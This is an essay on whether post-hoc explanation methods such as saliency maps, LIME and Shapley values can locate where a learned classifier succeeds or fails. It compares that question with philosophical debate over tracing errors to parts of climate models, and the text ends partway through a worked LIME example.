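# Whether post-hoc explanations can show where a learned classifier succeeds or fails

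## What it means to locate where a classifier succeeds or fails

A learned classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes by a rule fitted to labelled examples. Developers choose a general form for the rule, with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes the numbers until the program's outputs mostly agree with labels that people have supplied. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on machine learning, mention uses such as diagnosing skin cancer and searching for exoplanets. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers of simple units. Anyone with access to the network can look up every number in it, but so many units interact that, as Beisbart and Räz note, scientists cannot easily match the network's activity to features they recognise in the data. The model is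 opaque, meaning that its users lack knowledge of how it produces its results.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Developers often hope to use these explanations to learn where a mostly accurate classifier goes wrong, and whether it succeeds for a reason that will last. "Where" can mean a part of the input, a group of inputs, a component of the model or a source in the training data, and a method that finds one of these may not help find the others.

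### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back. Accuracy is the share of test examples the classifier labels correctly. Testing on held-back examples shows whether a classifier has merely memorised its training data, but it reveals few other faults, because a random split gives both sets the same peculiarities. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts this narrow generalisation with people's ability to apply skills in unfamiliar situations.

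A hypothetical hospital trains a classifier to detect a lung disease from X-rays. One of its scanners prints a small white mark in the corner of every image, and staff mostly use that scanner for very sick patients. The test set has 1,000 X-rays, and the training set has the same make-up. The trained classifier responds only to the mark.

| Patients | Images | Classifier's output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
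| Ill, marked | 450 | ill | 450 |
| Ill, unmarked | 50 | healthy | 0 |
| Healthy, marked | 25 | ill | 0 |
| Healthy, unmarked | 475 | healthy | 475 |

The classifier is 92.5% accurate overall, but it is always wrong on two of the four groups formed by crossing diagnosis with whether the image is marked. Breaking the results down by only one of these factors doesn't reveal the failures. By diagnosis, the classifier is right on 90% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. By mark, it is right on about 95% of marked images and 90% of unmarked ones.

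Accuracy also means little without a baseline. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everybody else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time.

The hospital example has a real counterpart. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random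 negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Four in five of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated ones, whose lives were in danger. Since guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, the model had still learned something besides the drain, unlike the invented classifier.

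### Right answers from a bad rule

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify by location. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Distinguishing these rules requires test data that differ systematically from the training data, not just new images drawn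 in the same way.

This is why we need to locate a classifier's successes as well as its failures. At the invented hospital, one bad rule produces all 1,000 outputs, including the 925 correct ones. At a second hospital with the same mix of patients but scanners that print no marks, the unchanged classifier would call every patient healthy, and its accuracy would drop to 50%.

A classifier can mislead even when the correlation it relies on is real. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed that treatment, they would have withdrawn the care that made its predictions correct.

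### Kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton distinguishes two things people want when they ask for an interpretable model. Transparency means understanding how the model works. Post-hoc explanation can give useful information without revealing how the model works. He adds that the distinction is not absolute.

Post-hoc methods fall into several families. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. A surrogate model is a simpler model that approximates the complex one, either for all inputs or, as in LIME, only for those near a single input. Visualisation methods show what a network responds to, for instance by adjusting an image to maximise the score for a class. Concept methods measure how much the output depends on a property that a person has named in advance. Example-based methods pick out training examples that resemble the input in the model's internal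 representation, or that influenced the output most. Other authors group the methods differently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), for example, puts natural-language explanations in a separate class.

The simplest feature attribution for images is the gradient heat map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A network's score is far from a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

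$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The heat map shows the size of these local weights. For a colour image, the value at row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest of the weights for that pixel's colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

A bright spot on a saliency map marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. The result holds only locally, and Lipton warns that changing one pixel may give a very different map.

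At the hospital, what the maps show depends on details of the network that can't be inferred from the 92.5% figure. If the score for "ill" rises in proportion to the brightness of the corner, the gradient is the same for every image, and all 1,000 maps show a bright corner. But networks commonly contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If such a unit detects the mark, it is off for an unmarked image and stays off under tiny changes to the corner, so the gradient there is zero. The maps for the 50 ill patients whom the classifier misses could then be blank in the corner, even though the classifier relies on it.

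The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to treat a white square in the corner of an image as the sign of a car. It scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on clean ones. The gradient map peaked on the square in 96% of marked images, but on the spot where the square would have been in only 56% of clean ones. For Grad-CAM, a related method that takes gradients at an internal layer, the figures were 100% and 92%.

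### Four answers to "where"

Some methods assign scores to parts of the input, training examples or components inside the model, which are three of the four senses of "where". Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these methods share their techniques. Researchers alter something and measure the change in output, take a gradient, or fit a linear approximation. The fourth sense is groups of inputs, and researchers find a weak group by counting errors instead.

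A feature attribution locates the part of the input that an output depends on. Suppose a classifier predicts lung disease from a mark in the corner of a hospital scan. A successful heat map highlights that corner both for a marked patient who is ill and for a marked patient who is healthy, even though the classifier is right about only one of them. This happens because the heat map is calculated from the model, the image and a chosen class, without the true label. Someone who knows about lungs and scanners has to judge that the output should not depend on the mark.

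A slice is a group of inputs that share a property and whose error rate can be measured. In this example, the slices that locate the failure are the two groups with zero accuracy. Slices show failure directly, but they require labels and a record of which images carry the mark. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that slicing by recorded attributes, the usual practice in medicine, misses failures caused by image properties that no clinical log contains. A slice also doesn't explain why the classifier fails. The unmarked ill patients are probably less sick than the marked ones, so a developer who saw only their error rate might conclude that mild disease is hard to detect.

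The answer might be a component of the model, such as a unit that responds to the mark. A researcher can check by ablating the unit (switching it off) and seeing how the outputs change. Without it, the classifier calls everybody healthy. It now classifies the 25 marked healthy patients correctly but the 450 marked ill patients incorrectly, and accuracy falls from 92.5% to 50%. This unit contributes more to accuracy than any other in the network, but it also causes every false alarm, and there is no separate faulty part to remove. That is awkward for the localisation criterion, an idea from the philosophy of computer simulation according to which a model is transparent when people can trace its successes and failures to its parts. People can do that here, but the successes and failures trace to the same unit.

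Work on a model's components also fits poorly into Lipton's division, because it starts after training but aims to explain the model's mechanism. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates this work from input attribution because it focuses on internal mechanisms. For finding faults, it seems more useful to count it as post-hoc and ask how well it finds them.

A failure can also be traced to the training data, in this case to the images in which the mark and the disease occur together. The most direct method, leave-one-out, removes a training example, retrains the model and compares the outputs. At the hospital it would find almost nothing, because the model would still learn the same association from hundreds of other marked images of ill patients. Zhang and colleagues list this failure to account for interactions between examples as a known weakness, and some later methods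 score examples by their effect in many different subsets of the training data. When it works, this kind of explanation comes closest to providing a remedy, which here would be to collect more images of healthy patients from the scanner that adds the mark.

### Faithful, revealing, noticed

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the maps bear no relation to the computation. So an explanation can help people spot errors without being faithful.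 Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. How to measure it is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

A faithful explanation does not necessarily reveal a fault, either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows why with two features. Let $Y$ be the class, let $X_2$ be noise unrelated to $Y$, and let $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the features, $X_1 + X_2 = Y$, and so gives the noise as much weight as the informative feature. An attribution that scores $X_2$ highly describes this arithmetic correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model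 exploits a link between $X_2$ and the class. The model uses $X_2$ only to cancel the noise in $X_1$. The same problem could arise in the hospital example. If the marking scanner also made whole images slightly brighter, a sound classifier might use the mark to correct for brightness before assessing the lungs, and a faithful heat map would highlight the corner containing the mark.

Attribution maps can also highlight a feature that the classifier doesn't rely on. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on no training images. Only in the first condition did the networks come to rely on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was no longer associated with the class. Yet all five attribution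 methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions, and whether it was informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in its attribution score. Someone who examined only the networks from the first condition would have correctly concluded that they relied on the watermark, but the same test would have given the same result for networks that did not. The study used five methods at default settings and did not include Grad-CAM, but its result is a good reason to want a comparison model before treating a highlighted region as evidence.

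A person also has to notice what the explanation shows. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. In the paper's user study, none of the three explanation methods tested helped participants who had not heard about the false cue beforehand.

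More information about a model can even make its faults harder to notice. Correll and colleagues showed 83 people the predictions of their unfair bar-exam model, with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail. Of the 28 who saw the least detail, 12 remarked on problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Those who saw the most agreed with the model 83% of the time, against 70% for the rest. Nobody in any group worked out that the model used only race and gender. The experiment shows that accurate information about a model may do little to help people see its faults. It is not evidence against feature attribution as such, because the researchers deliberately chose irrelevant detail and left out the feature-importance scores that would have exposed the model.

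## Climate models: tracing errors to parts of a simulation

The localisation criterion grew out of a dispute among philosophers, still unresolved, about whether climate scientists can trace a climate model's errors to its parts. A climate model is a program that simulates the atmosphere and oceans, starting from a description of them and calculating how they change over time. Tracing errors seems easier in a climate model than in a neural network, because people wrote the climate model's parts for known purposes and gave them names such as "clouds" and "sea ice", whereas a neural network's units acquire their roles in training.

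General circulation models simulate climate by dividing the planet into grid cells and applying the physics of moving fluids and energy to each cell. Clouds and turbulence are much smaller than a cell, so modellers write parameterisations, which estimate their combined effect on the cell. Parameterisations sit inside larger modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, counts both parameterisations and modules as sub-models.

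### From opacity to analytic understanding

Much of the philosophical work on opacity goes back to Paul Humphreys. In 2004 he called the path from a simulation's first state to its last epistemically opaque because people cannot directly inspect and check most of its steps. In 2009 he defined a process more generally as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because nobody could examine and justify every calculation.

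On this definition, opacity depends on who is looking and when. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it should come in degrees, because a modeller can learn more about a process over time and two modellers can know different amounts about it. If a process is essentially opaque, no one can reduce its opacity past a certain point.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what the relevant elements are. A simulation has far too many single additions for anyone to know them all, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant. Larger elements, such as the model's state at one time step, are clearly relevant, but a scientist can look them up. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems closer to what a modeller with a faulty model cares about,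 since somebody could check every addition in a run and still have no idea why the simulated Arctic is too warm.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, say that scientists have analytic understanding of a model when they can identify how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. This is the original form of the localisation criterion, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel has since disputed. Lenhard and Winsberg argue that for complex climate models, analytic understanding is "either extremely difficult or even impossible".

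### Why the parts are hard to separate

Modularity is supposed to make complicated things manageable. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. One builds stable groups of ten pieces and then joins the groups together. When the telephone interrupts him, he loses only the group he is working on, while his rival has to start the whole watch again. Engineers can also test each group separately and say what it does for the watch.

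Lenhard and Winsberg think climate models have only fuzzy modularity. The modules exchange data throughout a run, so the model's behaviour comes from their continuous interaction and not from adding up separate results. Suppose modellers install a new cloud scheme, and the simulated climate responds differently to aerosols (tiny airborne particles). As O'Loughlin explains Lenhard and Winsberg's view, the modellers can observe the new response but can't tell whether it comes from the cloud scheme's interaction with the chemistry sub-model, with the vegetation sub-model or with some combination of parts.

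The modularity is also fuzzy because modellers develop and test a new parameterisation inside the existing model, so the new part is shaped by what was already there. Lenhard gives the simplified example of a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up. It may have no direct physical meaning, so modellers can't measure it. Instead they tune it, holding the other parameters fixed and adjusting this one until the whole model gives realistic values for something like tropical cloud cover. If one of the other parameters is wrong, the tuning will tend to cancel the mistake. The model then gets cloud cover right because two of its parts are wrong in opposite directions, and correcting only one of them will make the results worse. A typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen parameters, most without a clear physical interpretation.

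Some of the adjustments are kludges, local fixes that work although no one has a good theoretical reason for them. Lenhard saw some in a laboratory where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel vessel for controlled reactions. Their simulation included a commercial software module whose code they could not read and whose quality they knew to be poor, so they modified their own code until the whole simulation behaved as expected in known cases. These modifications make sense only in combination with that module.

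Lenhard and Winsberg argue that modellers often can't easily remove a kludge because of what the philosopher William Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment. Later parts of a model come to depend on earlier ones, including earlier kludges, so changing an old part disrupts everything built on it. The model's structure then reflects its history as well as its physics. O'Loughlin doubts that this describes current practice, and notes that modelling centres sometimes rewrite large parts of their code.

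Together these features lead to what Lenhard and Winsberg call confirmation holism. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis, an assumption about the instruments, or some other part of the theory. Lenhard and Winsberg similarly argue that a comparison with weather records tests the whole model, and that scientists cannot assess the merits of each sub-model independently. They also infer that climate science will probably continue to have many models with different forecasts, since scientists who can't tell which parts are at fault have trouble settling on the best ones.

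All this makes it plausible that tracing an error is hard, but it doesn't show that nobody can do it. The difficulty depends on how strongly the parts of actual models interact and how much modellers know about them. Finding that out requires looking at scientific practice.

Lenhard and Winsberg briefly examine whether climate modelers have traced errors to parts of their models. Their evidence comes from intercomparison projects, in which many research groups run their models under the same conditions. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1989 and gave every group the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice. One early hope was to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its sub-components, but a 1998 review acknowledged that the project had revealed errors it could not explain. AMIP's successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), started with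 a similar goal, but that goal had almost disappeared from the proposals by the third phase. The Aqua-Planet Experiment simplified the models' task by fixing more conditions, but its scientists still postponed explaining why the models differed. According to O'Loughlin, this is virtually all the empirical evidence that Lenhard and Winsberg present.

### An example with two parts

An invented example shows how interactions between parts of a climate model affect attempts to measure each part's contribution to an error. A model's simulated temperature for a region differs from the observed temperature by 4 degrees. The modellers test a new cloud scheme and a new aerosol scheme by running the model with neither, with each alone, and with both.

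| Schemes replaced | Error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Clouds only | 1 |
| Aerosols only | 1 |
| Both | 3 |

Replacing the cloud scheme reduces the error by 3 if the modellers do it first, but increases it by 2 if they have already replaced the aerosol scheme. The same is true of the aerosol scheme with the roles reversed. The amount of error attributed to the clouds therefore depends on the order of replacement, and the model provides no basis for choosing one order over the other.

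In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change no more than one thing at a time in order to understand cause and effect. Many modellers work this way within a single model. James Hansen and colleagues, for instance, evaluated individual changes to the physics as they developed their "model II" from "model I" in the early 1980s. In the example, a modeller who tried each new scheme separately on the original model would find that each helps a great deal. It would be natural to install both, but the error would then be 3, and the modeller would discover this only by doing the fourth run, with both schemes in place.

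Part of the problem is that errors can fail to add up even when the temperature changes do. If each new scheme cooled the region by 3 degrees, a model that started 4 degrees too warm would be 1 degree too warm with either scheme and 2 degrees too cold with both. But an error of 3 degrees with both schemes can't arise this way, whatever the direction of each change. The schemes must also interact, so that together they shift the temperature by something other than the sum of their separate shifts.

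Game theory has a standard method of dividing a joint result among the members of a group, the Shapley value. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ parts that modellers might replace, and let $v(S)$ be the error after they replace the parts in a set $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

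The square bracket is the change in error from replacing part $i$ once the parts in $S$ are already new. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$. With two parts there are only two orders, and the cloud scheme's value is

$$\phi_{\text{cloud}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-4) + (3-1)\bigr] = -0.5$$

The aerosol scheme also gets −0.5. The two values add up to −1, which is the change in error from replacing both schemes.

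These averages make each replacement look like a mild improvement, but no actual replacement changes the error by half a degree. They also don't show that the best decision is to replace exactly one scheme. A second model might have an error of 4 with the old schemes, 3.5 with either new one and 3 with both. Averaging gives it the same Shapley values, −0.5 and −0.5, but its modellers should install both schemes.

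Shapley values are more useful when the parts interact weakly, because each part's contribution is then similar whatever order the parts are replaced in, and the average is close to the contribution in any one order. They are also a reasonable way to divide credit when it has to be divided. But calculating them exactly requires the model's error for every combination of old and new parts. With $n$ parts, that is $2^n$ versions of the model, or 1,024 for ten parts. The values also depend on which replacements the modellers have available.

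Lenhard and Winsberg evidently mean more by analytic understanding than knowing each part's Shapley value. If the Shapley value were enough, any model could be understood this way, however tangled its code, given enough computing time for the runs. The same issue arises with classifiers, because SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, computes Shapley values for the parts of an input. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAP as relating inputs to outputs, which leaves open how the model gets from one to the other.

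### Errors that scientists did trace

AMIP fixed sea temperatures in advance, so its atmosphere models did not need an ocean that moved heat. In a well-known diagnosis, Peter Gleckler and colleagues (1995) calculated how much heat the ocean would have had to carry in each of 15 models, given the energy that the model put into or took out of the sea surface. In some models, the implied heat flow across much of the Southern Hemisphere was northward, towards the equator, when it should have been towards the pole.

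The researchers suspected clouds from the start, because earlier work had shown that models disagreed considerably about how clouds affect the Earth's radiation. To test this, O'Loughlin reports, they compared cloud radiative forcing, the difference that clouds make to net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, in the models and in observations, and found important discrepancies. They also found that this forcing correlated with the energy flow at the ocean surface, as they had expected on physical grounds. When they repeated the heat-transport calculation with cloud values corrected from observations, heat in the Southern Hemisphere no longer flowed the wrong way.

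O'Loughlin and colleagues take this to show that the cloud components were the cause. They consider the objection that Gleckler's team only manipulated output data, and answer that the substitution isolated one component and that a well-understood physical link connects clouds to heat at the ocean surface. That link strengthens the case, but the team corrected a calculation and did not rerun the models with better cloud schemes or diagnose each model individually. In the invented example, a new cloud scheme removes most of the error, but so does a new aerosol scheme. A substitution that repairs a result therefore shows that changing one part is enough to repair it, but another part may be just as much at fault.

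A more recent diagnosis took far more computing. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their model new data on greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions, and its surface temperatures came out too high. O'Loughlin reports that they ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that its cloud-producing components were the primary cause, since cloud formation in the model depends on aerosols. Testing every combination of old and new versions in 300 runs would be possible for only eight parts. The scientists got further than such an exhaustive search would have because they knew the model's development and the evidence behind its sub-models, which gave them some idea where to look.

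The clearest case is probably a fault in the Community Earth System Model 2 (CESM2). The model's climate sensitivity, the long-run warming it predicts for a doubling of carbon dioxide, was too high. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, the problem did not show up in the standard CMIP simulations. Jiang Zhu and colleagues (2021) found it when their simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum, the cold peak of the last ice age, became unstable. The model's predecessor did not have this problem. When scientists restored the original scheme for cloud microphysics, which governs droplets and ice crystals, CESM2 behaved as expected. They then found and corrected erroneous settings for particle concentrations in the newer scheme.

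This is stronger evidence than a successful swap alone. The swap indicated which component to examine, and that component contained a mistake that people could recognise without the ice-age results. Exposing it took an unusual test, because a model that matches the present climate can contain an error that matters only in a much colder one. Similarly, a classifier's shortcut can go unnoticed until the test images stop resembling the training images.

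Other work on CESM2 is less conclusive. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference abstract, discusses sensitivity tests in which scientists replaced the schemes of several recent models one at a time. They concluded that the models' high climate sensitivity was likely due to more realistic treatments of clouds. These models represent the current climate better than their predecessors did, but their climate sensitivity is unrealistic. The abstract raises the possibility that a repair to the cloud scheme works only because of compensating factors elsewhere in the model, and it acknowledges that one-at-a-time tests have limits. If other parts of the model are compensating, asking which part caused the error may be misleading, since the new part could be better than the one it replaced.

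Scientists have also traced disagreements between models. Giovanni Pitari and colleagues (2014) compared four simulations of spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Only one model left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the aerosol particles, and the team explained step by step how the omission changed that model's ozone losses and made its polar temperatures fall further than the others'. This was feasible with four models and a detailed description of each.

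Sengupta and Boyle (1997) examined four AMIP models that had started from the same code. Three of them used the same scheme for convective clouds, which form when humid air rises, yet those three did not share a pattern of errors. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more. The analysis was statistical and identified only potential sources of error, but it shows that diagnosis can do more than confirm what modellers already believed about clouds.

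### What counts as tracing an error

O'Loughlin draws on cases like these to make three objections to Lenhard and Winsberg, which he labels inconsistency, obscurity and mismatch.

The charge of inconsistency is that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists tracked down some errors in the intercomparison projects, but seem to claim that no one can say where a model's errors come from. Frigg, Thompson and Werndl (2015), in *Philosophy of Climate Science Part II*, also read them as making this radical claim, which the successful diagnoses would refute. But Lenhard and Winsberg's wording is often more careful. In their abstract, they allow that analytic understanding may be extremely difficult rather than impossible. In a passage quoted by Newman (2015) in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, they write that modellers are "likely to continue to be unable" to attribute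 successes and failures to modelling assumptions. A handful of diagnoses can't refute that forecast, though a steady supply would count against it. AMIP alone had 26 diagnostic subprojects, and several of them identified sources of error.

O'Loughlin uses "mismatch" to mean that the evidence doesn't fit the conclusion. Fuzzy modularity, kludges and entrenchment are features of an individual model, but the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite occurred in projects that compared many models. AMIP had 31 modelling groups. Their models differed in many unsystematic ways, and knowledge of how each group had tuned its model mostly stayed with that group. No one could rerun dozens of such models hundreds of times to find out which difference mattered. A shortage of observations to compare the models with may also have hindered diagnosis. So the failures could have occurred even if every team had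 fully understood its own model.

This objection seems right, though limited, and it fits the successful cases, since the emissions study and the CESM2 study each concentrated on a single model. O'Loughlin argues that we can't determine from the projects' record which explanation is correct. He doesn't claim to have shown that the complexity of individual models played no part in AMIP's difficulties.

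The charge of obscurity is the most fundamental, because it concerns the criterion itself. Analytic understanding requires knowing "the extent to which" each sub-model contributes, and O'Loughlin finds it unclear what would satisfy this. He imagines a holist responding to the case of the 300 runs. The holist might say the scientists showed that the cloud components produce the error in conjunction with the rest of the model, but not that those components are truly to blame, or whether they are 100% or 50% to blame. O'Loughlin replies that a holist could say this about any diagnosis. Error diagnosis would then be impossible in principle, and there would be no reason to consult the scientific literature. Lenhard and Winsberg do consult it, so they can't have meant to rule out diagnosis in this way.

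The invented example suggests that the holist is right that there may be no correct percentage of blame for each part. When the effect of replacing one part depends on which others have already been replaced, the shares depend on the rule used to divide the total. But the modellers in the example don't need shares. From four runs, they can learn everything about the two schemes that matters to their decision, including that they should not install both. Even if this falls short of analytic understanding, it is enough for someone repairing a model.

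O'Loughlin would judge a diagnosis partly by whether scientists can predict what else they would find if the suspected component were the cause, and then check. Gleckler's team did this when it predicted that observed cloud values would correct the heat transport. A better test would also distinguish the main suspected cause from the alternatives, which in the invented example means trying the aerosol scheme as well as the clouds. O'Loughlin proposes that climate scientists compile an "error repertoire" that lists past errors, their sources and how people detected them, and gives guidelines for diagnosing new ones. He would also like scientists to write down which errors they expect from which sub-models before they look at the output, so that they are less likely to fit an explanation to whatever appears. He suggests starting with three or four models and involving their developers.

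Other philosophers have answered Lenhard and Winsberg by pointing to successful diagnoses. O'Loughlin lists Frigg and colleagues among them, along with Lenhard himself, in a 2019 paper with Martin Carrier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* asks whether the holism affects all models and whether it will last. Scientists can run the atmosphere, ocean and ice modules separately as well as together, and newer intercomparison projects compare these runs to learn how each module performs. A module running alone behaves differently from one that is exchanging data with the others, as a holist could object, but the difference between separate and combined runs measures the interaction.

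Lenhard has since restated the argument in a broader and milder form. In the final version of *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, published in 2018, he claims that modularity tends to degenerate in simulation modelling generally, for reasons inherent in the method. His 2016 draft illustrates this with quantum chemistry, where a widely used theory became accurate enough for chemists only once they could adjust many parameters. Those adjustments also make it hard to reconstruct why the predictions succeed. Modellers can't simply give up tuning, because such models depend on it to work. But Lenhard also says in the draft that holism comes in degrees, and that programmers could in principle keep their code clean, though he thinks deadlines and borrowed software usually prevent it.

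Newman suspects that much of the trouble comes from a failure to apply good software engineering, which could be remedied. He cites a study of a large commercial system over six releases and 17 years. Defects that involved more than one component took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as single-component defects, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. Those figures support Lenhard and Winsberg's view that faults spread across several parts are much harder to deal with. However, 80% of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20% of the components, so the engineers knew roughly where to look. The study doesn't show whether defects in climate models are similarly concentrated, since a commercial program doesn't simulate a planet whose parts interact.

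O'Loughlin and colleagues would like machine-learned climate models to allow the same sort of diagnosis, but they accept that physics-based models have fuzzy modularity and that knowledge of their components comes in degrees. They concede that a cloud scheme can be causally relevant to a model's high climate sensitivity without completely explaining it, because the scheme interacts with the rest of the model. They suggest that scientists may need a further kind of understanding, of how components interact.

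## LIME and the classifier that told wolves from huskies by snow

Climate scientists can test whether a model's cloud scheme causes an error by replacing the scheme and running the model again. Neural networks lack such labelled parts, but anyone who can run one can change its input and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a feature-attribution method based on this idea, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. The method became very popular. A December 2024 search reported in *Green LIME* (2025) found over 1,000 articles with LIME's full name in their title, keywords or abstract.

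### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME explains a classifier's output for one input in five steps.

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. It makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing. In the original version, a missing image patch turns grey.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the class in question.
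4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the scores from which parts are present. The fitted weights are the explanation.

Let $f$ be the classifier's score for the class and $x$ the original input. For each copy $z$, let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are present. LIME looks for the simple model $g$, from a family $G$, that minimises a sum of two terms:

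$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how badly $g$ matches the classifier on the copies, with close copies counting for more:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ non-zero weights so that people can read the result. Finding the best such model exactly would take too long, so they first select $K$ parts with the lasso, a standard statistical method, and then fit the weights by least squares.

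The software that most people use differs from this description. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) lists its default settings for images. The software makes 1,000 copies of the image, removes each patch from each copy with a probability of one half, and fills each removed patch with that patch's average colour instead of grey.

### An example with three patches

Suppose a photograph consists of three patches: snow on the left, snow on the right and an animal. Suppose also that a classifier gives it a wolf score of 0.9 if at least one patch of snow is visible and 0.1 otherwise. There are only eight combinations of patches, so we can use each once instead of sampling. We choose $\sigma$ so that each missing patch halves a copy's weight.

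| Visible patches | Weight | Classifier's score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left snow, right snow, animal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Left snow, right snow | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Left snow, animal | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Right snow, animal | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Left snow | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Right snow | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Animal | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

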